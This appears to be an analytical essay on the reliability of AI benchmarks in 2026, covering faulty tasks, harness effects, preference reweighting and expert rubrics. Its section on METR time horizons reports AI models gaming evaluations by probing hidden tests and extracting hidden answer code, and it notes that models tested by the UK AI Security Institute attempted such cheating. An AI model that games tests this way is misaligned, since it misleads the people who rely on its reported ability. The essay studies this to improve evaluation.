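An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and OpenAI reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code examined each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken ones (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks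 were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it.

The faults included strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which can make correct work fail and so understate a model's ability. Some tests also had low coverage, which can overstate ability by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

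These figures imply that the leading model passed many broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have got at least 14.4 points from broken ones. Tasks whose main fault was low coverage can account for at most 9.4 of those points. The remaining 5 or more (at least 3.6 by the agents' count) must come from tasks where the tests or the instructions worked against correct solutions. A model could pass such tasks by guessing or remembering what the original developers had done. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it noted alongside the SWE-bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

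### FrontierMath's corrected problems

Answer keys seem less prone to error in mathematics. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the several hundred very hard problems in FrontierMath, nearly all of which are unpublished. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and code checks the answer.

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity or a mistake in the answer key or checking code, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected edition followed in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

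The errors may explain some earlier findings about what models could not do. At the time of GPT-5, Epoch AI counted the problems that any model had ever solved, added a generous allowance for further attempts, and concluded that models could solve at most 70%. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, many of the remaining 30% may have been faulty rather than too hard.

Scores on the corrected edition are much higher. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the hardest tier, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. The corrections can't account for most of this rise. Epoch AI fixed only 12 problems in that tier and removed 7, leaving 43. Even if Opus 4.5 was tested on the old version and all 12 corrected problems were counted as right, its score would have been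 below 40%.

FrontierMath also has close ties to a competitor, its funder OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Comparing OpenAI's scores on those 50 with its scores on the rest would give some indication of whether its access helps. Even with this access, OpenAI was behind on the hardest tier in June, when Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 13 points.

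FrontierMath gives no credit for abstaining either, so a model gets nothing for pointing out that a problem has no valid answer. SOOHAK, a newer benchmark by 64 mathematicians, contains 99 deliberately faulty problems and gives credit on them only for identifying the fault. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that every model identified the fault in fewer than half of them. The open model GLM-5 identified the most, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which had done best on SOOHAK's ordinary research-level problems. Larger models with more time to reason solved more problems but were not correspondingly better at noticing when a problem had no solution.

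### The same model in different harnesses

Scores also change with the harness, even when nothing is wrong with the tasks. For agents, the most important part of the harness is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and controls its steps. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises an analysis by Epoch AI, which found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. By comparison, the best score on that benchmark rose six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

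Question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to the test set-up, but it still affects their scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt wording and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The company hosting an open model can make a far bigger difference. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the same questions through some providers and below 40% through others. The causes included cut-off answers and settings that never reached the model.

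A careless set-up can expose the answers to the model being tested. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, briefly drew attention by beating much larger models on SWE-bench. The test environment contained each project's entire version history, including the later fixes, and the model had read the solutions there.

The harness can also make a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

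That seems right for a ranking of models, but a customer who will use OpenAI's features may care more about the higher figure. A common harness can also be unfair if it happens to suit the way one developer trains its models. A careful evaluator can at least describe the set-up and check it against known results. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety documented its hardware and tested its scaffold by reproducing OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4.

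### Three ways to count cheating

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It records how long each task takes people and how often the model succeeds, then fits a curve of success rate against task length. Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that the model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

In June 2026, METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. In METR's examples, quoted in Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, the model used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained and extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The last column of the table is a made-up example in which a model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three.

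| Treatment of cheating | METR's time horizon | Success rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The curve usually falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate change in the success rate can move the 50% point by many hours.

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out overrates a model that cheats mainly when it can't do the task, because the easier attempts remain. Counting cheating as success measures how well a model can obtain a passing grade, which is not the ability METR set out to measure. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

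A developer who rewards a model during training for passing automatic tests, without noticing when it cheats, teaches it to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. This doesn't show how the models learned to cheat, but evaluators can no longer treat a passed test as proof that the model did the work.

### Can rankings be right when scores are wrong?

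Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks have been valuable for their rankings rather than their absolute scores. ImageNet evidence for this comes from differently built datasets and from a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues made a new test set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new set, but the order of the models hardly changed, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* recounts.

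Hardt's group reports on its Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that when annotators are unreliable, a benchmark's designer does best to collect only one label per item. Several labels per item would correct some mistakes, but using the same effort to label more items separates the models better. This fits the formula above as long as the mistakes are unrelated to the models, so that $r$ is about the same for all models.

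FrontierMath's wrong answer keys may come close to meeting that condition, since there is no obvious reason why a mathematician's mistake would favour one company's model. SWE-bench does not meet it, because its narrow tests favour models that remember the original code. Changing the scaffold can also change a ranking, because it moved the scores of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 by different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol's place in a ranking by time horizon would depend on how METR counted its cheating, unless all the other models cheated to a similar extent. Hardt's argument is good for the ImageNet era, but the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to rely on it for coding agents.

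Differences in how much models have practised the tested task can also distort a ranking, so Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave every model the same relevant training before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version of this remedy that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training examples. Models ranked quite differently on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, before this training, but the two rankings agreed much better afterwards.

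That agreement suggests uneven practice had distorted at least one of the rankings. It doesn't show that the new order is correct, because two benchmarks can share a fault. The method also evens out familiarity with a type of task, which is different from memory of a particular fix. Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model this way.

### Publishing an audit trail

Bean and colleagues ended their review of 445 benchmarks with recommendations for improving construct validity. Designers should define the property they want to measure, keep other factors from affecting the score, choose representative items and prepare for contamination. They should also compare models with statistical tests, analyse the models' errors and justify the claims they draw from the score. A function name that the model has no way of knowing is a clear example of another factor affecting the score. OpenAI found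 such cases essentially through error analysis, 18 months after releasing SWE-bench Verified.

Ganhotra proposes that no leaderboard be published without an audit trail. The trail would cover how reviewers checked the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the designers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants companies' internal benchmarks to meet the same standard. OpenAI, for instance, announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, but disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how it was vetted.

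The second score could be the most useful part. Two models that each solve 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified tie at 80%. If one passes 10 of the 82 faulty problems and the other passes 40, the first would score 93% on the remaining 418 problems and the second 86%.

Audits are becoming cheaper because AI agents can now do much of the reading and testing, but the agents can't yet replace people. OpenAI's engineers found 49 more broken tasks than its agents did. Hardt also warns that when the tested models are at least as good as the model judging them, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

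Publishing a full list of hidden requirements would also give developers answers to train on. Epoch AI keeps nearly all FrontierMath problems private because the benchmark's value depends on secrecy, but it publishes the number of problems it has corrected and removed. The risk of training on answers hardly applies to SWE-bench Verified, because its problems and solutions are already public and OpenAI no longer reports scores on it. OpenAI could therefore release its 138 verdicts with little harm.

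## 2026: Reweighting benchmarks to match human preferences

A benchmark with no faulty questions may still rank models differently than their users do. Because human votes are slow to collect, several groups have tried to make faster tests reproduce the ranking people would give. Gutierrez and colleagues did this by giving some questions more weight than others.

### Choosing the most informative questions

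Researchers already had ways to treat questions unequally, but for a different purpose. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates how much each question reveals about the ability of whoever takes the test. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability. The question's difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. Its discrimination, $a$, is how sharply that chance rises with ability.

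If one model's ability is 0.5 above a question's difficulty and another's is 0.5 below, then with $a = 2$ they succeed 73% and 27% of the time, so the question separates them well. With $a = 0.5$, they succeed 56% and 44% of the time, and it would take many such questions to tell them apart.

Gutierrez and colleagues describe three methods that draw on this idea or have the same aim:

- tinyBenchmarks (2024) groups questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, and keeps one question from each group.
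- metabench (2025) drops questions that are too easy, barely distinguish models or repeat information from other questions. It then predicts the full score from the rest.
- Fluid benchmarking (2025) picks questions to suit the model's ability, so a strong model gets harder ones.

These methods shorten a benchmark or make it more precise, but they don't change what it measures. They estimate ability only from right and wrong answers, not from users' preferences. If a medical exam is a poor guide to clinical work, a 100-question version that produces the same ranking will be an equally poor guide.

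Careless selection of items can also change what a test measures. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) compared ten ways of shortening a set of benchmarks for audio models, which process speech. The full set had about 16,000 items from 40 tasks. Fifty items chosen by the best method gave scores that correlated at 0.93 with the full scores. Items drawn at random with equal weight on each task reached 0.86, and the method based on item response theory did no better. The 50 items on which models differed most reached only 0.72, probably because they came from a few tasks and so neglected the others.

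### How BenchAlign learns its weights

Gutierrez and colleagues' method, BenchAlign, starts with a list of results for each model, with a 1 for every right answer and a 0 for every wrong one. An ordinary benchmark adds these up. BenchAlign first multiplies each result by a weight, so that model $i$ scores

$$s_i = w_1x_{i,1} + w_2x_{i,2} + \dots + w_Mx_{i,M}$$

where $x_{i,m}$ is its result on question $m$. To find the weights, the method needs a target ranking of some models. For each pair in which the target places model $i$ above model $j$, it calculates a loss:

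$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

The loss is close to zero if $i$ is far ahead and grows steadily if $i$ falls behind. A computer adds up the losses for all pairs and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total. Developers use the same kind of loss to fit reward models.

Suppose that a benchmark has three questions and that users prefer model B, although model A gets more of them right.

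| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Right | Right | Wrong | |
| Model B | Wrong | Wrong | Right | |
| Weights at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | A 2, B 1 |
| Weights after one step | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.37 | A 1.27, B 1.37 |

At the start, B trails by one point and the loss is 1.31. To reduce the loss, the method lowers the weights of the two questions that only A got right and raises the weight of the third. With a step size of 0.5, each weight changes by $0.5 \times \text{logistic}(1)$, or 0.37. B is now ahead and the loss is 0.65, although neither model has changed an answer.

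It is easy to find three weights that rank these two models correctly, because they only have to fit one preference. Similarly, with about 21,000 weights and fewer than 4,000 models, some set of weights will reproduce almost any ranking of the models used to find it. The weights should therefore be judged by whether they also rank new models correctly.

BenchAlign also allows negative weights, so a wrong answer can raise a model's score. Gutierrez and colleagues kept them because a question that mostly low-ranked models get right still helps predict the ranking.

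### Results on larger models

The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks with 21,606 questions. The researchers set aside one benchmark, IFEval, and used a reward model to score every model's answers to its 541 prompts for either helpfulness or honesty. These scores determined the target ranking. That left 21,065 questions in 52 tasks for BenchAlign to weight.

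In the hardest test, the researchers fitted the weights on 3,852 smaller models and then used them to rank 142 models with about 70 billion parameters or more. The table shows pairwise accuracy for two targets of each kind, each named after the reward model that produced it.

| Method | Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | Helpfulness (GPT2) | Honesty (ArmoRM) | Honesty (DPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, equal weights | 54% | 48% | 56% | 57% |
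| tinyBenchmarks | 54% | 49% | 55% | 56% |
| metabench | 56% | 48% | 58% | 58% |
| Best single task | 68% | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| BenchAlign | 78% | 62% | 77% | 75% |

As expected, tinyBenchmarks and metabench did about as well as the ordinary score they imitate. BenchAlign did much better, but the fairest comparison is with the one task out of 52 whose ranking came closest to the target. On the first target, using that task alone achieved more than half of BenchAlign's gain. On the second, it did as well as BenchAlign, which learned 21,065 weights.

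Accuracy was higher when the researchers held out models at random. With 2% of the models held out, BenchAlign reached 87% on the first target, against 72% for equal weights. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of models in the fitting data. Another possible reason is that many models on this leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models, so a random split puts closely related models in both the fitting and held-out sets.

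The results for verbosity fit this second explanation. When the target was a ranking by verbosity, BenchAlign's accuracy was 77% on a random tenth of all models but only 48% on the largest models, where equal weights reached 54%. Right and wrong exam answers probably reveal little about a model's wordiness, but may well reveal its family. Weights that depend on a model's family would be of little use for a model from a new family.

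BenchAlign also needs data on roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions for its best results. Shortening the benchmark first with metabench reduced the number of questions to 1,500 with no loss of accuracy.

Reducing the number of models is harder. Gutierrez and colleagues found groups of 20 or fewer that worked about as well as the full set for nearly every target, but only by trying many groups and checking which ranked the test models best. Nobody could choose a group this way in advance, and the best of many groups does well partly by luck. They also failed to predict the good groups from the models' families and generations. The requirement for 1,000 models is a serious obstacle to using real votes, because even the large study of Arena data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* covered only 243.

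### Reward models in place of people

No one asked people which of these models they preferred. ArmoRM's helpfulness score is based on human ratings, but the honesty scores come from reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's preferences. The honesty scores therefore predict what GPT-4 would label honest. The scored answers were also unusual, since IFEval consists of requests such as one for a rap without the words "Yo", "check" and "peace".

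BenchAlign reached 78% on one helpfulness target and 62% on the other, so its results depended heavily on the reward model. If both targets had captured what people find helpful, they would have ranked the models in much the same order, and the results could hardly have differed so much. At least one target must therefore be a poor substitute for human judgements.

In a further experiment, Gutierrez and colleagues used four more reward models to score answers to mathematics problems. On a random tenth of the language models, the Spearman correlation between the equally weighted benchmark's ranking and each reward model's ranking ranged from 0.18 to 0.60. They present this as a test of whether BenchAlign can handle varied preferences, and it did beat the other methods on that split. But all four reward models were trained on the same three preference datasets, so most of the variation between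 their rankings presumably came from how each one was built and trained.

Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may miss some of the variety in human preferences. They also note that anyone who already has a reliable ranking may not need a new benchmark, though the weights could still be useful for later models that nobody has rated yet. They think the method suits benchmarks that already partly agree with the target, and they offer it mainly as a tool for studying where benchmarks fall short.

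### Would the weights survive training?

BenchAlign gives more weight to questions that predict the target ranking, whatever their subject. To see which questions it relied on, Gutierrez and colleagues used a ranking of models by physics scores as the target and gave it questions from six tasks with little connection to physics. The questions with the largest weights included a puzzle about where a teacher would look for her gradebook and a request for 100 random names in capital letters. Several geometry problems had weights close to zero.

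These choices are probably not arbitrary. In another experiment, runs from different random starting points agreed on about 86–91% of the most heavily weighted questions. Perhaps models that can keep track of a gradebook also tend to be good at physics because they are better in general.

That connection could disappear once developers train for the benchmark. A developer who drilled a model on gradebook puzzles would raise its score without teaching it any physics. This is causal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, where the measure and the goal are correlated but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Practising for an ordinary mathematics benchmark at least teaches a model mathematics, which gives that benchmark some protection that a heavily weighted question with no visible link to helpfulness lacks. A negative weight would even reward developers for making a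 model worse at the task.

Gutierrez and colleagues applied their weights only to existing models, whose developers had no reason to train for those weights. A proper test would be to train a model on the most heavily weighted questions and then ask people whether it had become more helpful. Without such evidence, the weights seem better suited to a company choosing privately between finished models than to a public leaderboard.

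### Ranking models by how well they judge

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) introduces AlignEval, a benchmark that evaluates models less directly. It shows a model pairs of answers written by others and measures how often the model picks the same one as a stronger judge. It does not grade the model's own answers. The assumption is that a model which recognises good answers can usually write them too.

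To test the assumption, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers of 15 models with those of a baseline on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and used the results to rank the models as writers. The 15 models then judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers ranked them as judges by their agreement with GPT-4o. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97.

This figure depended on discarding the pairs, about half of the total, for which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers appeared in the opposite order. With those pairs included, the correlation was 0.79. On AlpacaEval's more open-ended prompts, it was 0.84 even after the same filtering.

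AlignEval consists of 2,671 of the remaining pairs, with verdicts from either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since the verdicts are stored, testing a new model incurs no judging fees, compared with about $20 for Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues then ranked 23 models with several benchmarks and compared the results with Arena's style-controlled ranking from April 2025. They also averaged each benchmark's ranking with IFEval's.

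| Benchmark | Spearman correlation with Arena | Averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.92 | – |
| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| AlignEval, Claude's verdicts | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's verdicts | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The combination of AlignEval and IFEval matches the more expensive Arena-Hard, but IFEval alone does better than AlignEval alone. With only 23 models, the improvement from 0.92 to 0.95 may be chance, so AlignEval's contribution remains uncertain.

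The figure for AlpacaEval is lower than the 0.98 its developers reported on 38 models in 2024. Liu and colleagues suggest that the drop comes from testing stronger models, which are harder to rank. A benchmark's high correlation with Arena on one set of models may therefore not hold for later models.

AlignEval shares BenchAlign's weakness because it measures an ability that correlates with giving good answers. Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a model's rank by training it as a judge, without improving what it writes. Averaging AlignEval with IFEval makes this harder but not impossible. Self-preference is also a problem. The version that used GPT-4o's verdicts ranked an earlier GPT-4o second, while the version that used Claude's verdicts ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

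### Asking people about voice assistants

For their study of audio models, Gan and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States. Each participant talked to one of seven models for ten minutes and then rated the experience on a six-point scale. Some of the 776 conversations were free chat, while others involved tasks such as booking a flight.

The full benchmark of about 16,000 items correlated at 0.85 with users' overall satisfaction, and a subset of 200 items did equally well. But seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.98.

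Users' comments suggest what the benchmark missed. Of the dissatisfied users, 42.8% complained about robotic speech and 17.2% about wordiness, but only 8.7% about poor speech recognition. Qwen3-Omni scored higher on the benchmark than a system built around GPT-4o-mini (0.575 to 0.498), yet users rated it lower (4.2 to 4.5).

Gan and colleagues then learned a weight for each item, much as BenchAlign does, but fitted the weights to satisfaction ratings instead of a ranking. With 100 items, the correlation rose to 0.98. They acknowledge that this figure is inflated, because in each round they fitted the weights on six of the seven models and then calculated the correlation over all seven. They use such figures to compare sets of items. In a separate check on held-out models only, reweighting still beat the unweighted scores for subsets of more than ten items.

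The study has ratings from people for only seven models, whereas BenchAlign covered thousands of models but had no ratings from people.

### Arena's predicted votes

Arena has both human votes and a large number of models. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's score before people have voted on it. The estimate comes from a reward model that Arena trained on millions of its votes. It works in four steps:

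1. Take real prompts from the site, each with an answer that another model has already given.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Let the reward model score both answers, and turn the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new one. A lead of 0.4, for example, becomes $\text{logistic}(0.4)$, or 60%.
4. Add these predicted votes to the human votes for other models and calculate ratings in the usual way.

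This takes less than an hour. The leaderboard labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. For pairs of models more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time, even though a 10-point lead means winning only about 51.4% of comparisons. These figures come from Arena itself, and they measure only how well AutoEval predicts the preferences of Arena's voters, including their taste for long or cheerful answers.

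AutoEval is probably harder to exploit than BenchAlign, because its reward model scores the answers themselves. A developer has to produce answers that score well, and people may also like those answers. Image generators provide some evidence for this. In October 2026, Arena reported that training on 5 million of its votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria, had moved the model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live leaderboard.

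But a model can also exploit a reward model's mistakes. *Strong Reward Only*, another study of image generators, found that training against several reward models at once does not in itself prevent this; the outcome depends on how reliable the reward models are. Live votes would eventually expose a model that had exploited AutoEval's mistakes, but its developer could already have quoted the early score at launch.

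Arena also suggests using AutoEval to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation. A company that could screen its own unreleased variants this way would no longer need thousands of votes for each one. It could compare far more than the 27 variants Meta reportedly tested before Llama 4, and choose the one best suited to Arena's voters.

### Whose preferences?

Each of these methods aims to produce a single ranking, which depends on who supplied the preferences and what they asked the models. To record how raters differ, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published PRISM in 2024, a dataset that links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their backgrounds and what they say they want from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues concluded that it matters which people provide the feedback.

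Scale AI's SEAL Showdown also records who its voters are. People use the site to chat with a model of their choice. It occasionally shows them a second, anonymous answer from another model and lets them vote for the one they prefer. Scale AI reported in September 2025 that users came from every inhabited continent, with 32% in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. But 89% had a college degree, more than half had an advanced or professional degree, and only 7.4% were 55 or older. English accounted for 65% of prompts.

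The mix of voters' ages can decide a ranking. Suppose that users under 55 choose model A over model B 55% of the time, while older users choose B 70% of the time. If everyone votes equally often, A wins 53% of the votes with Showdown's mix of ages. If 35% of voters were 55 or older, B would win 54%. A benchmark aligned with the first ranking would place A above B, the wrong order for most older users, even if it reproduced the votes accurately.

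An average over prompts can also mislead people who mainly need help with hard problems into choosing the wrong model. Showdown includes several Claude models in two versions, one of which spends extra time reasoning before it answers. In the overall ranking, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1094 without the extra reasoning and 1067 with it. But when Scale AI compared the two versions of the Claude models directly, the reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts. These prompts had little effect on the overall scores because most users asked easier questions. The published scores also adjust for loading time. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, so the adjustment lowers the scores of the slower versions.

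One alternative is to replace the single ranking with several. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a dataset of 128,287 comparisons between 53 models, used to rank models separately for individual prompts. BenchAlign could, in principle, also learn separate weights for each group of users, but it would need reliable ratings from each group for many models. If a rating takes 1,000 votes and people aged 55 or older cast 7.4% of all votes, the site would have to collect about 13,500 votes per model to rate it for that group.

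## 2025–2026: Measuring what preference votes miss

Even a perfectly representative group of voters can't judge faults they don't notice, such as a chatbot's failure to mention a warning sign in a reply about chest pain. From 2025, several organisations built evaluations to catch such faults. Some had experts set the criteria or compare the work, while others used language models to check facts or search records of what an agent had done.

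### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data and found significant gaps. Gutierrez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that scores on MedQA, which takes its questions from medical licensing exams, correlate weakly with clinical performance. The experiments were only a proof of concept, but the result is unsurprising because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, whereas patients forget to mention things and have to understand the reply.

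OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations instead of exam questions. It has 5,000 of them, mostly synthetic, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Scoring works as follows:

1. For each conversation, physicians list what a good reply should include or avoid, and give each criterion between −10 and 10 points.
2. The tested model writes the next reply.
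3. GPT-4.1 decides, criterion by criterion, whether the reply meets it.
4. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the highest possible total.

Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a six-week-old baby, and the physicians give 10 points for urging the parent to get medical help at once, 6 for explaining how to take the temperature, 4 for plain language and −9 for suggesting aspirin. A plainly worded reply that urges the parent to get help but also suggests aspirin scores $(10+4-9)/20$, or 25%. Without the aspirin suggestion, it scores 70%. A parent who doesn't know that aspirin is dangerous for babies might like both replies equally.

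OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with that of physicians. On five of seven themes, the model agreed with the physicians more closely than the average physician did. The comparison covered only 34 general criteria that several physicians had agreed on. Most of the other criteria were written by one physician for one conversation, so GPT-4.1 may be less reliable on them.

Rubrics also have side effects. Completeness accounts for about 39% of HealthBench's criteria and accuracy for about 33%, and the formula deducts nothing for length unless a criterion mentions it. In the example, adding a paragraph about thermometers raises the better reply from 70% to 100%, even if a frightened parent doesn't want to read it. Developers who train for the score therefore have a reason to make the model mention everything a physician might have listed. The score also gives no credit for useful remarks that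 no physician thought of, and may not penalise mistakes that none of them foresaw.

HealthBench is probably closer to what patients need than an exam is, but it measures whether physicians would approve of a reply. Finding out whether a reply helps people make better decisions would require studying the people who read it.

### Professional work in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asks models for finished work, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs. Another professional from the same occupation compares the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 came first,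 with graders rating its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of cases.

This is still a pairwise preference, but the grader knows the job and spends more than an hour on each comparison, on average. Appearance may still have influenced the result. OpenAI found that Claude did especially well on layout and visual polish, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Good layout is part of the job when the task is to make slides, but it could also lead a grader to overlook a wrong figure.

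OpenAI also built an automated grader. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The experts' rate is low, partly because raters disagree about taste, so the small gap doesn't show that the grader is almost as good as a person. Random disagreement largely averages out over 220 tasks, but a systematic preference, for example for a certain style of report, does not. Two graders with the same agreement rate can differ greatly in how much of their disagreement comes from such preferences.

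### The Artificial Analysis index

Because expert graders are expensive, Artificial Analysis made its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, in which a language model compares the work. GDPval-AA is part of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. Customers and the press often quote that number to say which model is best, so the choice of benchmarks in the index matters a lot.

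In January 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped tests on which leading models had little room to improve, including MMLU-Pro, and added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, CritPt has 71 unpublished physics problems at PhD level. The best model at the time solved 11.6% of them, and several solved none. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but its hallucination rate was 58%, compared with Gemini's 88%.

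Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. In *AI #192* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the new ratings "make a lot more sense", but complained that nobody could use Carbon yet. Without access, outsiders could not compare its first place with their own experience.

Agreement with informed opinion is some evidence that an index is valid, but it is easy to overrate. An evaluator who kept changing the mix of tests until the ranking looked right would only summarise what experts already believed. Stronger evidence would be that the index predicts how well models do on work that wasn't used to choose its tests. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks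 at the frontier.

### Checking facts on Arena

Arena has to deal with a similar problem on a much larger scale, because most of its voters are not experts in whatever they are asking about. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of the answers. Style control takes away credit for length and formatting without checking a single fact, whereas the new ranking looks for errors directly. Arena describes the procedure:

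1. Draw a random sample of battles.
2. Break each answer into separate claims and keep those that are objective and possible to check on the web. A president's age qualifies, while an opinion about the president's performance does not.
3. Have search agents look for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose accuracy it has verified.
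4. Average the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the "factuality battle", and a larger gap makes for a stronger win.
5. Fit one set of ratings to the human votes and the factuality results together.

For step 4, let $\bar t_A$ and $\bar t_B$ be the average probabilities for the two answers. The result for A is

$$f = \text{logistic}\!\left(\frac{\bar t_A-\bar t_B}{\tau}\right)$$

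where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much a given gap counts. Arena chose it so that the factuality results vary as much as the human votes do. The ratings then minimise a combined Bradley–Terry loss,

$$\text{loss} = (1-w)\,\text{loss}_{\text{votes}} + w\,\text{loss}_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty on extreme ratings. The weight $w$ is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking reflects only votes, and at 100% only facts.

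Suppose there are only two models, A and B. Voters prefer A 60% of the time, but B does better on facts, so A's average factuality result is 40%. If each loss is an average over its battles and we ignore the small penalty, the fitted probability that A wins is $0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 55\%$. A's lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 35, but A is still first.

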